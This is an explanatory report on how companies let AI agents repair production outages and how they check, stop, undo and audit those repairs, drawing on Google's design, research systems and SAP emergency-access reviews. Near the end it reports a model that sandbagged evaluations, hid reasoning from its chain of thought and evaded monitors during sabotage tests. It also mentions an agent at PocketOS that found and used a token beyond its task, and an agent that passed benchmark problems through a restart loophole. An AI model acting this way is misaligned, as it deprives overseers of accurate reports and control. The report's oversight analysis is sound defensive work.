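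Operators also have a strong reason to measure honestly in private, since an overrated agent would cause outages in their own services. The systems are therefore unlikely to be useless, but this is a weaker reason to trust the published percentage, which may come from the categories in which the agent did best. An operator could resolve much of this doubt by letting an outside reviewer examine a random sample of incidents, including those the agent handed to a person.

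### Why a high average can mislead in an emergency

Routine incidents are common, so they dominate any average success rate. Suppose an agent handles 900 routine incidents and 100 new ones, and fixes 98% of the routine ones and 20% of the new ones. It fixes 902 of the 1,000 incidents, a success rate of 90%. If it had failed on every new incident, the rate would still have been 88%.

The incidents that call for emergency powers are a different mix because a company can approve the repair for a familiar fault in advance, as a standard change, and give the agent a narrow permission for it. The company needs the emergency route mostly when no such repair exists or the usual one has failed. If half of the incidents that reach this route are new, the same agent succeeds in only 59% of them. The percentages are invented, but SREGym's results on unfamiliar failures suggest that a gap of this kind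 exists.

Some serious emergencies have familiar causes. A bad release can take down an entire shop, and a rollback usually fixes it. The high success rate on routine incidents therefore supports letting an agent roll back a release, but it is poor evidence for giving the agent wider powers in case something stranger happens.

Averages across systems can mislead. Hu (2026), in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, examined benchmarks that test how well methods find the causes of failures from recorded data. For each system, Hu picked the method that did best across the others and checked how it did on that system. This picked the worse method on up to five of 11 systems, and in one case it lowered accuracy by 24.8 percentage points. A company that buys the top agent on a leaderboard may therefore get one that does worse on its own systems than a lower-ranked agent.

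The online shop needs to know how often the agent's first rollback of the checkout restores payments without breaking anything else. It can start by having the agent propose repairs for real incidents while engineers make the actual repairs, then comparing the two. This will quickly show whether the agent is often wrong, but it can't establish that serious harm is rare. At two checkout failures a month, the shop would need more than twelve years to see 300 repairs, so most of its evidence will have to come from faults it injects into a test copy.

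## Checking, stopping and undoing an agent's fix

Even a well-tested agent will sometimes propose a wrong repair, and nobody can predict which one. A company therefore needs ways to catch a bad repair before it runs, stop it partway through, or reverse it afterwards. Google has published a design that covers all three, and researchers have tested other designs on systems they broke on purpose.

### From proposal to execution at Google

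The five autonomy levels that Malesevic and Heiser use for Google's agents divide the work as follows, with automatic monitoring at every level:

| Level | Investigates | Approves the fix | Carries it out | Directs a repair of several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial autonomy | Software | Person | Software | Person |
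| L3, high autonomy | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| L4, full autonomy | Software | Software | Software | Software |

An L4 agent could handle an incident that no playbook covers by trying one remedy after another and reversing any that made things worse. Agents start at L2 and move up for a particular kind of incident once their proposals have matched engineer-verified answers often enough to be statistically convincing.

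Suppose requests start failing in one of Google's cells, which are large groups of machines managed together. AI Operator, Google's repair agent, receives the alert, pursues several lines of investigation at once and proposes to "drain" the cell, or send its traffic elsewhere. It can't run the command itself, so it has to send a request to Actus, a separate system that controls the tools for changing production and turns each request into an exact plan.

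Actus checks that the request belongs to an open incident and looks for other actions under way. It does a dry run, which shows what the command would change without changing anything. It also scores the risk, which depends on the state of production at the time. Draining a cell may be safe on a quiet night but dangerous at the regional peak, when the other cells have little spare capacity.

If the risk is too high or production looks abnormal, Actus downgrades the request from L3 to L2 and asks an engineer to approve it. An agent may therefore need approval for an action it took alone the day before. A serious outage is an abnormal state, so the agent is most likely to need approval when speed matters most. The downgrade still seems right, because agents do worst on unfamiliar failures.

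None of these checks can show that the repair is the right one. A dry run of iLert's rollback, for example, would not have revealed the reopened security hole. The check for other actions addresses a different problem, conflicting updates. In an example from *OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026), a scheduling agent relying on out-of-date data marks a service as offline while an operator marks it as online. If the system accepts both updates, the service's recorded status flips back and forth.

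After a repair, AI Operator waits for a set period and finishes if the alert has cleared, although, as ITBench showed, a cleared alert is weak evidence that the repair worked. If the alert hasn't cleared, AI Operator investigates again and proposes another fix. If it can't find the cause, or the incident falls outside its limits, it passes its notes to an engineer.

### The Red Button

Google's engineers can use what Malesevic and Heiser call a "Red Button" to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw L3 rights from all agents so that each repair needs approval. Google intends it for catastrophic, complex outages.

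Pausing an action can itself cause harm. For example, stopping a rollback halfway may leave half the servers on the old version and half on the new one. Blocking new actions and letting the current one finish is usually safer, unless the current one is causing the damage. Withdrawing L3 rights lets agents keep investigating, but sends every proposal to engineers who may already be overloaded.

The button is part of Actus, so it works even if the agent would ignore an instruction to stop. But it can only stop actions that go through Actus, so it would not have disabled the token the agent at PocketOS found. A company therefore also needs a quick way to cancel every credential the agent could have reached.

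A person has to press the stop button, and often does so too late to stop a fast agent. Google therefore also requires automatic "circuit breakers", which cut off an agent that gets stuck in a loop or uses too many resources. The online shop's limit of one restart and one retry is a simple breaker. A second breaker could block the agent whenever the error rate rises within a minute of its last change. The shop should test the breakers and the manual stop in drills, as Microsoft recommends for last-resort accounts.

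### What Google uses now

AI Operator currently works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. L4 is still a goal. For this phase, Malesevic and Heiser have the more modest aim of letting agents fix routine, predictable incidents alone, such as a local shortage of capacity, so that engineers can concentrate on new and complex ones. Some of the safeguards are also requirements that they don't report having met. For example, they require that no tool be able to take down production by itself, whoever uses it, but they don't say how many of Google's tools meet that standard.

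Google's command-line assistant for engineers has less freedom than AI Operator because a human must approve every proposal, according to @IT's *猶予は5分 Googleは生成AIで障害対応をどう効率化しているか* (2026), a Japanese trade-press account. Each of its tools carries a label such as safe, reversible or destructive. A separate policy check can forbid a global restart during peak traffic, or require two people to approve an action. Google Cloud calls human approval important "at the moment" and expects this to change as confidence in the agents grows.

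Malesevic and Heiser don't report how often Actus downgrades a request, or how often engineers then reject the downgraded request. Those figures would help outsiders judge whether the checks catch real mistakes. Malesevic and Heiser's levels mainly determine who approves and who acts. Bilal and colleagues propose that an operator specify more for each level, including which tools the agent may use, what evidence it must produce, how many actions it may take and who must be ready to reverse them.

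### When it is worth waiting for a person

While an L2 agent waits for approval, the outage continues. The following model is purely illustrative. It extends the earlier comparison between a ten-minute check and a second outage by adding how often the agent is right and how many errors the approver catches:

Cost of waiting = c × w

Benefit of waiting = (1 − p) × q × H

Here c is the outage's cost per minute, w is the number of minutes waited, p is the chance that the proposed fix is right, q is the share of wrong fixes that the approver catches, and H is the average harm a wrong fix does.

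Suppose the outage costs $1,000 a minute and approval takes 12 minutes, about as long as in the checkout example. Waiting then costs $12,000. If the agent is right 90% of the time and the approver catches half of its wrong fixes, the approver prevents a wrong fix in 5% of cases (0.1 × 0.5). The average benefit of waiting is therefore 0.05 × H, where H is the harm a wrong fix would do, in dollars. This equals the cost of waiting when H is $240,000. The agent should act at once if a wrong fix would do less harm than that, and wait for approval if it would do more.

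If the only harm is more downtime at the same price, $240,000 equals four more hours of outage. A pointless restart might add a minute of downtime and a rollback to the wrong version perhaps 20, so neither justifies a 12-minute wait. By this estimate, AWS's rule that an operator must approve every write is too strict for some simple repairs.

The result depends heavily on p and q. The next table keeps the $12,000 cost of waiting and gives the harm at which approval starts to pay. The top and bottom rows use the invented success rates for routine and new incidents from the earlier example:

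| Chance that the fix is right | Approver catches half of wrong fixes | Approver catches one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 98% (routine incident) | $1.2 million | $6 million |
| 90% | $240,000 | $1.2 million |
| 20% (new incident) | $30,000 | $150,000 |

The model leaves out some effects. An approver may reject a correct fix, which prolongs the outage. She may also catch more errors if she takes longer, so w and q may not be independent. And each minute of an outage may do more harm than the last, for example when a disk is filling up.

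### A tired approver and a hard limit

Malesevic and Heiser warn that engineers who keep reviewing code line by line as AI multiplies the amount of it will tire and start "rubber-stamping". An engineer woken for her third approval of the night may well do the same. If she catches only one wrong fix in ten, waiting for her approval no longer breaks even. It still costs $12,000 but prevents only $2,400 of expected harm (0.1 × 0.1 × $240,000).

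For very harmful actions, waiting for approval still prevents more expected loss than the delay causes, but it offers little protection. Suppose a wrong deletion would cost $5 million and the agent is wrong one time in ten. Without approval, the expected loss is $500,000 each time the agent proposes a deletion. A tired approver reduces that to $450,000. If the system blocks all deletions by the agent, that loss falls to zero, however tired the approver is and however often the agent is wrong. A person then has to carry out the correct deletions, but these are rarely urgent.

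This is the main argument for hard limits, which don't rely on the agent's judgement or the approver's attention. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) takes the idea further by letting its agent describe repairs only in a small language with seven kinds of action, so the agent can't express a forbidden action. A separate program checks each proposal's scope, type of action and conflicts with other repairs. If it rejects a proposal, it returns the reason, and the agent may try again up to three times.

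A permitted action can still be wrong. He and Yu give the example of an agent that deletes an "unused" database without knowing that a second system depends on it. Their OpenKedge system checks each proposal against the current state of production before granting narrow, short-lived access of the kind AWS uses. This check helps if OpenKedge has a record of the dependency, but without one it may approve the deletion.

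A company can also test its approvers by occasionally including a proposal it knows to be wrong in an emergency drill and counting how many engineers reject it. This gives a rough value for q, though engineers are likely to be more alert in a drill than at three in the morning. If only about one in ten engineers reject it, longer approval forms probably won't help, and the company should limit what the agent can do instead.

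### Where the calculation fails

The model needs a value for p, and in a new kind of incident nobody has one. The agent's average success rate is no substitute, and its stated confidence may be wrong for the same reason as its diagnosis. From his work as a reliability engineer at Anthropic, which makes Claude, Palcuie (2026) reports in *Can Claude Fix Itself?* that Claude is extremely good at reading logs but still tends to confuse correlation with causation when it looks for a root cause. If p could be anywhere between 20% and 90%, the break-even harm with an alert approver is between $30,000 and $240,000. A repair that could do $100,000 of harm falls within that range, so the model can't be used to decide that case.

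Irreversible harm is the more serious problem. In the model, a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $240 million counts the same as a certain loss of $240,000. A large cloud provider might be able to average such losses over many incidents, but a company bankrupted by the first one can't. Some losses, such as the loss of a patient's only medical record, have no sensible price. A favourable average isn't enough reason for an agent to take an irreversible action on its own.

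### Trying the repair on a copy first

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing each repair in a simulation before it reaches production. In the paper's system, GuardedAct, a language model may suggest five kinds of action: restarting a service, draining it, shifting its traffic, limiting its requests or rolling back its configuration. The simulation uses simple stand-ins for the real services that replay the last five minutes of measurements. GuardedAct applies the repair there and follows its effects for 60 simulated seconds.

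It then estimates the "blast radius", which is the amount of traffic that the repair would disturb in connected services. It combines this with a score for how easily people can reverse that type of action:

Rollback confidence = 1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − r)

B is the repair's blast radius, and Bmax is the largest blast radius among the repairs suggested for the incident. The reversibility score r is 0.90 for a configuration rollback and 0.10 for a restart. GuardedAct carries out the repair by itself if the result is at least 0.6, and otherwise asks a person. It therefore carries out a restart by itself only if the restart's blast radius is at most 44% of Bmax.

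Cai and colleagues injected five types of fault into a test social network, 100 times each. When the language model acted directly, the service recovered in 64.0% of trials, and 25.6% of previously healthy services got worse. With GuardedAct, recovery rose to 87.4%, and the share of healthy services that got worse fell to 5.2%. The simulation added about eight seconds per action, and GuardedAct sent 35% of actions to a person. Much of the improvement came from restricting the model to the short list of actions, which reduced the share of healthy services that got worse to 14.2% even without simulation.

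The formula has weaknesses that matter in an emergency. A configuration rollback can never score below 0.90, so it passes however much traffic it would disturb. The formula also scores each repair only against the other suggestions. If all of them are dangerous, the least dangerous may pass. If the only suggestion is a restart, it scores 0.10 and goes to a person, even if it would disturb very little. A fixed upper limit on the blast radius would solve the first two problems.

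Some of the results are also hard to interpret. The average recovery took 61 seconds, but a person had to consider about a third of the actions, and Cai and colleagues don't describe how they handled those cases. At a threshold of 0.3, GuardedAct referred only about 5% of actions to a person, and 94% of trials recovered. Yet removing the threshold reduced recovery by 14 to 20 percentage points from its usual level, a surprisingly large drop for so few extra actions. The tests used one application, and Cai and colleagues warn that a repair aimed at the wrong service can look safe in the simulation.

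### Deciding whether to act at all

GuardedAct chooses between acting and asking a person. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adds the options of waiting for more evidence and doing nothing. These are useful because a repair might turn a temporary disturbance into an outage.

Dai and colleagues keep three risks separate: how far the effects could spread, how hard the action is to reverse and how uncertain the prediction is. They measure uncertainty by how much five prediction models disagree. The system rejects an action if any of the three risks exceeds its limit. For example, restarting a database and clearing a cache might each have a 70% chance of success, but the restart could affect far more services and is much harder to reverse, a difference that an average can hide.

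In one test, the network connection to a payment service failed. The standard runbook specified a restart, which could have corrupted payments in progress and affected six other services. The system rejected the restart because its irreversibility score was 0.59, above the limit of 0.55. The system drained the service's connections instead, and the incident ended after 52 seconds.

The main experiment used a train-booking application with 41 services and 11 types of fault. The runbook's repairs failed or made things worse in 18.3% of cases, compared with 11.2% for the new system, which sent 36.5% of cases to a person. The share of incidents resolved rose only from 76.1% to 78.6%, including cases that people resolved.

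The improvement may come more from handing cases to people than from choosing better repairs. Dai and colleagues' formula divides false repairs by all decisions, including those the system passes to a person. If the 11.2% was calculated this way, at least 17.6% of the repairs the system made itself were wrong (11.2 divided by 63.5), which is close to the runbook's rate. Handing over doubtful cases is still worthwhile, but someone has to be available to take them.

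An operator can set a target rate for false repairs, but the system doesn't guarantee meeting it. The measured rate was 11.2% with a target of 10%, and 7.8% with a target of 5%. The system learned from simulated operators instead of real incident records. It chose from 12 fixed actions, so it couldn't decide, for example, which version to roll back to.

The system refers fewer cases to the on-call engineers when they are busy. At a high workload it referred 2.8% of cases, compared with 7.2% for a version with a fixed threshold. Engineers are often busiest during a large, unfamiliar outage, when the agent is also least reliable. So although referring fewer cases makes sense if tired approvers catch few mistakes, it would be safer to respond to a high workload by allowing the agent fewer actions than by letting it take more of them without approval.

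### Undoing a repair that fails

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, let the agent try a repair and reverse it if the system gets worse. Theirs is the research agent that later did well in SREGym. STRATUS has separate agents for detection, diagnosis, repair and undo, and the first two can only read. It treats each repair as a transaction, a group of commands that it keeps or reverses as a whole:

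1. Record the state of the system before the repair.
2. Run up to 20 commands.
3. Measure how bad the situation is now, using a weighted total of alerts, broken service targets and unhealthy machines. A complete crash counts as infinitely bad.
4. Keep the changes if the total is no higher than before. Otherwise, reverse them.

Chen and colleagues prove that a transaction can't leave the system worse than it was when the agent began. This follows because diagnosis changes nothing, STRATUS keeps a repair only if the total hasn't risen, and undoing a repair returns the system to its earlier state. In one of their examples, a faulty software image raises the total from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15.

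The proof covers only the state before and after each transaction, but customers also experience what happens in between. In another example, the total rises from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9. The total also leaves out anything that nobody measures. STRATUS would have kept iLert's rollback because the total doesn't include security holes.

In the tests, STRATUS, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, solved nine of AIOpsLab's 13 repair problems when it could undo failed repairs and try again. It solved three when it could retry without undoing, and two when it had only one attempt per problem. Failed repairs tended to leave the system harder to fix. These are small numbers from an old model, but the effect is large enough to be plausible. A reliable undo would be a good reason to let the shop's agent retry more than once, although STRATUS averaged more than 13 minutes per problem with undo and retries,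 compared with just over one minute for a single attempt.

STRATUS also solved nine of ITBench's 18 repair problems, but that result is less convincing. In eight problems it used the restart loophole, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge may not work on real faults.

The guarantee depends on a perfect undo and on only one agent making changes at a time. STRATUS can make its own agents take turns, but it can't control an engineer working on the same outage. If she changes a setting while the agent's repair is running, the undo could erase her change. A company could prevent this by locking the affected service for everyone, as long as engineers can break the lock.

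Yang and colleagues, who built the AOI agent, criticise STRATUS for linking reasoning too closely with execution. In AOI, one component plans but can't run commands, a second can only read, and a third runs only commands on a strict list. The criticism is fair for STRATUS's repair agent, which plans repairs and carries them out, but not for its diagnosis agent, which can't change anything.

### Actions that nobody can undo

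If STRATUS can't reverse an action, it rejects the action or replaces it with one it can reverse. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. This works well for files and settings, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover everything, particularly data inside an application and contact with outside systems.

**Deleted data.** A backup restores only what existed when somebody made it. PocketOS initially had to restore from a three-month-old backup. An update can also involve deletion. In *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) asked early agents to move a virtual machine to a cheaper pricing type. On Azure, this means destroying the machine and creating a new one, so the agent first has to save a copy of its disk. Three of the four agents had trouble with this step. Newer agents would probably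 do better, but an approver who sees only the word "update" may still not realise that the old machine will be destroyed.

If a repair makes the shop send 10,000 customers a false cancellation notice, restoring the previous version won't retrieve the emails. It also won't reverse the payments if a restarted service processes its queue again and charges customers twice. The shop can send a correction or a refund, but each is a new action with its own risks. The agent should therefore have to ask before it restarts anything that sends messages or moves money, unless the software can recognise and ignore repeated requests.

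**Changed schemas.** A schema is the structure of a database, such as which columns its tables have. If a release removes the column for delivery notes, adding it back creates an empty column. Even a change that deletes nothing gets harder to reverse as new data arrives. If a new version stores each address in four columns instead of one, the old version can't read addresses saved since the release, so rolling back only the program would break deliveries. Many teams keep the old column for a while and fill it along with the new ones, so that either version works.

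**Rolling back can remove later fixes.** Suppose that version 40 of the checkout worked, version 41 introduced a bug that has only now caused an outage, and version 43 fixed a security hole. Rolling back to version 40 restores payments but also reopens the security hole. Malesevic and Heiser call this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem" (a pull request is a proposed code change). They expect it to get worse as AI tools write more code, because more changes will accumulate before anyone discovers the bug.

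They suggest using feature flags, switches that turn off one part of a program without replacing the rest. A flag is quick to use and easy to reverse, but a developer has to build it in before the outage. They also want AI to write a small patch that fixes the bug and keeps the later changes. The patch would avoid losing the security fix, but it puts new code into production during an outage, whereas version 40 has worked before. A flag is the better choice for an unattended agent.

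GuardedAct's high reversibility score for configuration rollbacks doesn't account for this danger. An engineer can easily reapply the newer configuration, but she can't undo what an attacker did while the security hole was open. The shop could have its release system mark every version that changes the schema or contains a security fix. The agent could then roll back on its own as far as the latest marked version, but would need a person's approval to go further.

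## Reviewing the fix and the access afterwards

At 02:33 the online shop's engineer confirmed that the rollback had restored payments. Her colleagues still have to find out whether the rollback should stay in place, whether anyone used the emergency access for something else, and why a faulty configuration reached the checkout. Organisations often cover all three questions in one meeting or form, although a good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to another. An engineer may repair the checkout correctly but look up a colleague's salary in the same session, or may use the access only for the repair but choose one that reopens a security hole.

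### Separate reviews of the change, the access and the cause

The shop could divide the work like this:

| Review | Question | Reviewer | Deadline | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Was the fix sound? | Someone who knows the checkout and neither made nor approved the fix | Next business day | Keep the fix, replace it or reverse it |
| Access | Did the borrower use the access only for its purpose? | The controller of the emergency role | One or two days | Close the review, discipline somebody or narrow the role |
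| Cause | Why did the checkout fail? | The checkout team and one outsider | About a week | Repair the fault, the alarm or the release process |

The deadlines are suggestions. The access review deadlines come from an example in Mastering SAP's *Configure SLAs for Firefighter Audit Log Workflow Review*, which gives a controller one day to review a session if the firefighter ID is very high-risk and two days if the ID is high-risk. SAP's software calculates the due date from the risk level the company has assigned to the ID.

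Two days is a long time to wait for a review when an agent made the repair, because an agent that chose a bad repair at 02:28 may choose the same one at the next alert, perhaps an hour later. Until the change review is finished, the organization should require the agent to get approval before it repeats that kind of repair.

The access review can end in discipline, which is a good reason to keep it separate from the cause review. People describe their mistakes more freely in a meeting that can't lead to punishment. Nobody can discipline an agent, so if the reviewers find a problem with how an agent used its access, the response should be a narrower role, different instructions or the loss of its permission to act alone. If the agent had more access than it needed, the reviewers should also ask who granted it.

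Reviews by users after a change can miss unauthorised code. The Florida Auditor General's *Florida Accounting Information Resource Subsystem (FLAIR) and Selected Information Technology General Controls* (2026) examined how the state's finance department changes its accounting software, and found that for one smaller system the department had no procedure for matching changes in production against approved requests. Managers "mistakenly believed" that users' reviews after each change would detect unauthorised code. Users can tell whether a report is right, but they can't see an extra line in the program that produced it. The department didn't review the code beforehand either, because the only developer who understood it had also written it.

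The audit covered both ordinary and urgent changes, but its recommendations suit emergencies. The Florida Auditor General wants the department to keep copies of the code from before and after each change, and to check what reached production against its tickets. An organization using an agent could compare each of the agent's writes in the cloud provider's log with the list of approved repairs. Any write without a matching approval would go to the controller, even if the service is working.

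### EU financial firms must approve an emergency change afterwards

Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 lets EU financial firms postpone part of the review of an emergency change, but not skip it. Article 17 requires the later approval for patches and even temporary workarounds, so a fix that a duty manager approves at night still needs approval afterwards.

The article sets no deadline for the review. A bank that reviewed its emergency changes once a quarter might satisfy the wording, but a bad patch could then run for three months before anyone looked at it. The article also doesn't specify what happens if the reviewer refuses to approve a change. It does require firms to have procedures for aborting a change or recovering from one that failed. A bank should make sure these also work for a patch that has been running for a day. Firms must also identify how a change might affect existing security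 measures, and doing so would have exposed the problem with rolling back iLert's network policy.

Article 17 covers all changes to software, systems and security parameters, whoever or whatever makes them. If a bank's agent patches a server by itself, an independent "function" still has to approve the patch. The article doesn't specify that this function must consist of people, so a bank might try to give the job to a second agent. The second agent would not be very independent if it used the same model as the first or read the same faulty data.

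### How an SAP controller examines a session

SAP's procedure for firefighter IDs is a fully worked-out access review. Suppose the analyst who borrowed the payments ID has finished repairing the supplier payment run. According to SAP's *Monitoring the Emergency Access Session*, the controller can receive five types of log from the payment system:

| Log | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Transaction log | Which SAP transactions the analyst ran |
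| Change log | Which business records she changed |
| System log | Whether she used the debugger to replace values in a running program |
| Security audit log | Security events that the system recorded |
| Operating system command log | Changes to operating system commands |

The report shows the old and new values of changed fields. In SAP's example, a firefighter changed a supplier's house number and phone number. The controller can see exactly what changed, but needs to know the business to judge the change. A new phone number has no obvious connection with fixing a stalled payment run, and it could help a fraudster if staff later called that number to confirm a change of bank details.

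NTT DATA's *What is the SAP GRC Firefighter Controller?* gives controllers a checklist. They should check that there is an incident number, that the firefighter properly explained the purpose when she borrowed the ID, and that she picked the right ID for the job. Then they should compare what she did with what she said she would do, look for fraudulent or unauthorised actions, and ask whether the situation was an emergency.

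In the worked example, a firefighter runs SPRO, the transaction for configuring SAP, without declaring it first. The controller discovers this by comparing the declared activity with the transactions in the log, and sends the request back so the firefighter can update her information. The company should keep her original declaration alongside the new explanation, because if she could overwrite it, every declaration would end up matching the log.

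A controller who is satisfied presses "Submit and Close". One who isn't can ask the firefighter for more information or forward the request to somebody else, but can't reject it, as SAP's *Reject button is not visible to Controller/Approver* confirms. This makes some sense, since rejecting the request wouldn't undo a session that is already over. It also means that a closed request proves only that someone signed off the log. A controller who suspects fraud needs to know whom to tell, and the company has to arrange that outside the workflow. Within the workflow, the company can at least make the comment field mandatory, so that the controller has to write down a conclusion.

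A controller shouldn't be able to approve a log of her own work. The software blocks one way of doing this when the company sets up access. SAP's *Firefighter user and controller/owner cannot be the same person* describes the error that appears if an administrator tries to assign an ID to its own owner or controller. A separate block applies during the review, but itelligence's *The Importance of Firefighter Log Analysis for SAP GRC Firefighter Controller* explains that it depends on two SAP corrections, one in the central access system and the other in the system where the firefighter works. A company should test this block by having a controller try to approve her own session. It should also check who may receive forwarded requests. Mastering SAP describes a setting that allows either any user or only controllers to receive them, and allowing only controllers is safer.

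### Sessions that never reach a reviewer

An ID may have no controller, for example because the last one left the company. SAP's support note *Firefighter logs are not processed when no controller is maintained* covers this problem in two older versions and lists a setting called "Allow Firefighters with no controller" among its keywords. SAP's *Firefighter log review cannot be set up for escape path* adds that in version 10.1 the review request can't go to a substitute reviewer either. The analyst could do her work, return the ID and never hear from anyone, and no controller would see an overdue review in their inbox.

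Logs can be missing even when there is a controller to review them. SAP's *EAM*, a note on emergency access management that also covers the newer version 12.0, describes sessions whose logs are empty or incomplete, or that produce no review request. Only some sessions are affected, which makes the cause hard to find. itelligence lists mismatched time zones between the two systems as one possible cause. A controller who opens an empty log therefore has to find out whether the analyst did nothing or the software failed to collect her actions.

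NTT DATA explains that auditors checking months later whether controllers did their job can search for all the review requests in a period and see the status of each. But this search won't show sessions that never produced a request. The company should therefore use the payment system's own logon records to count the sessions involving a firefighter ID, and compare that figure with the number of completed reviews. If there were 40 sessions and 38 reviews, somebody has to look for the missing two. Naming two controllers for every ID makes a gap less likely, and if one of them ever has to use another ID, the other can review that session.

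The same failure could easily happen with agents. A team that sets up an SRE agent in an afternoon may not think to name someone to read its logs. The online shop should refuse to activate the agent's emergency role unless the role has a controller who still works at the shop.

### The record of an agent's repair

A reviewer needs more evidence about an agent's repair than about a person's, because nobody can ask the agent the next morning what it remembers. For the checkout rollback, the record should contain:

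| Evidence | At the online shop | Where it should come from |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The failure rate from 02:10 and the alert at 02:12 | Monitoring system |
| Model and prompt version | The exact model, its standing instructions and its list of tools | Agent platform |
| Permissions | One rollback of the checkout configuration, expiring at 02:42 | Access system |
| Calls and results | Every command with its reply, including refused and failed ones | The systems that received the commands |
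| Approver | The engineer's name, the time and the request as she saw it | Approval system |
| State before and after | Both configurations, and the failure rate before and after the rollback | Release and monitoring systems |

Reviewers need to know which model and prompt version the agent used, because either can change between the repair and the review. If the agent rolled back to the wrong version, the team will want to replay the incident to see whether the agent repeats the mistake. That test is worth little if the supplier has since replaced the model. Even with the same model, the team should run the test several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt.

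Records of refused commands are also worth keeping, because an agent's controller would want to know that it had tried to delete a database, even if the attempt failed and did no damage.

OpenKedge, a system by He and Yu that checks each proposal before granting access, keeps much of this in an "evidence chain". Each entry links a proposal to the information available at the time, the policy decision, the permission granted and the result. AWS's CloudTrail instead records each API call separately, so a reviewer may see that somebody shut down a server but has to look elsewhere for the reason. OpenKedge also joins the entries with cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. Altering an old entry would change its fingerprint and break the link to the next one.

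The chain makes later tampering visible, but it doesn't correct a false statement the agent made at the start. He and Yu tested the system in their own simulations and assume that nobody has compromised the log itself, so a company that copies their design should keep the log where the agent can't write to it directly. Article 12 of the regulation on EUR-Lex already requires EU financial firms to protect their logs against tampering and deletion, detect when logging fails, and synchronise their clocks. Synchronised clocks help a reviewer work out whether an error began before or after the agent's change.

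An agent's repair is in one respect easier to reconstruct than a person's, because the agent's platform can save each step as it happens. Malesevic and Heiser report that Google stores every run of its AI Operator. Google found that the history of a human repair is often scattered across chat messages, incident notes and typed commands, and built software to piece it together.

### Why the agent's own account isn't enough

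After a repair, an agent can write a fluent summary of what went wrong and what it did. The summary is useful, but the same model wrote it and made the diagnosis. If the agent dismissed the real cause because it was pursuing another anomaly, as agents did in the SREGym tests, the summary will probably omit that cause.

Many models also produce a chain of thought, the text in which they reason before they act. Malesevic and Heiser want agents to log it, including the hypotheses they considered and how confident they were. Reviewers can learn a lot from it about how a diagnosis went wrong, but it's weaker evidence that nothing improper happened.

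That evidence may be getting even weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra's "monitorability" is lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

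These were mostly adversarial tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they don't show that a repair agent running on Astra would hide anything. OpenAI also found Astra better aligned overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if the monitors read the chain of thought, Astra may have received fewer flags partly because it writes down less. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

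Reviewers should therefore rely on logs written by the affected systems to establish what happened. If the agent reports one rollback but the cloud provider's log shows a rollback and a change to an alert threshold, reviewers should go by the cloud log. The agent may have omitted the threshold change without intending to deceive, because it considered the change too minor to mention or lost track of it in a long investigation.

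System logs have gaps too, as SAP's do if a company hasn't switched on the right logging, and they rarely record why somebody made a change. The agent's narrative is still the quickest way to learn the reason, and a reviewer can test it by checking whether the log lines the agent cites exist and predate the repair.

### When the log has the administrator's name on it

It is harder to tell who made a change if the agent used a person's credentials, as Azure SRE Agent can with on-behalf-of access. Suppose the system's log lists 14 writes under an administrator's name between 02:27 and 02:33, but the agent's platform recorded only 11. The other three could be the administrator's own work or agent commands that the platform failed to save. If she was working on the same service at the time, her memory may be the only remaining evidence of who made them.

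Reviewers can narrow this down by matching session numbers, network addresses and times. This is much easier if the administrator stays out of the affected system while the agent holds her credentials, since every write in that period must then be the agent's or an intruder's. She is responsible for lending the access and for its scope. Blaming her for each command the agent chose would be unfair, and would teach administrators to refuse requests they should grant.

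Malesevic and Heiser avoid the problem by requiring a unique identity for each agent, distinct from any human's, and a permanent record of everything it does. Article 21 of the EU regulation for financial firms, published on EUR-Lex, also requires firms to limit shared accounts as far as possible and to make sure that "users are identifiable for the actions performed" at all times. A bank that lets its agent borrow credentials would need a reliable second record to meet that standard.

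### How long it takes to read everything

If a controller needs 20 minutes to review a session properly, 40 sessions a month take about 13 hours, which a company can fit into somebody's normal job. At 1,500 sessions a month, the reviews take 500 hours and would occupy about three people full-time.

Some companies have far more. SAPinsider describes an Indian conglomerate with over 5,000 firefighter sessions a month, which would take nearly 1,700 hours to read at that rate. Its controllers treated every log alike, whether someone had changed critical data or only opened a few screens, and the review had become a "checkbox exercise". Controllers frequently approve logs without looking at them closely, according to Lee, the editor-in-chief of SAPinsider's magazine, so a company can have a signature for every session and still know almost nothing about what happened in them.

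The conglomerate bought software from ToggleNow that reads the logs first. It applies fixed rules and closes a log itself if the session contained nothing critical, for example if the firefighter only displayed data. Logs with changes to master data (lasting records such as supplier details) or financial transactions go to a controller. In the first four weeks the software closed 3,395 logs, about 80% of the total according to SAPinsider. By the second month the total had fallen to 1,520, and the software closed 1,282 of them. The remaining 238 would take a controller about 79 hours at 20 minutes each.

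The case study promotes a commercial product, and its figures aren't quite consistent, because it also gives 3,395 as the total number of logs before the drop. It reports that auditors found no problems, but that doesn't show how many improper sessions the software closed. The rule about displaying data is also less safe than it looks, because in a payroll or hospital system, simply reading data may be the worst breach a firefighter can commit.

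Agents could make the review load much heavier, because fatigue doesn't limit how many sessions they open. They could also make each session quicker to check if their permissions are narrow, although narrow permissions slow down the repair itself. An engineer with a broad firefighter ID might do almost anything, so somebody has to read the whole log. If an agent's credential allowed only one rollback of one configuration, a simple program can confirm that the log contains that rollback and nothing else.

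### Letting a model do the first reading

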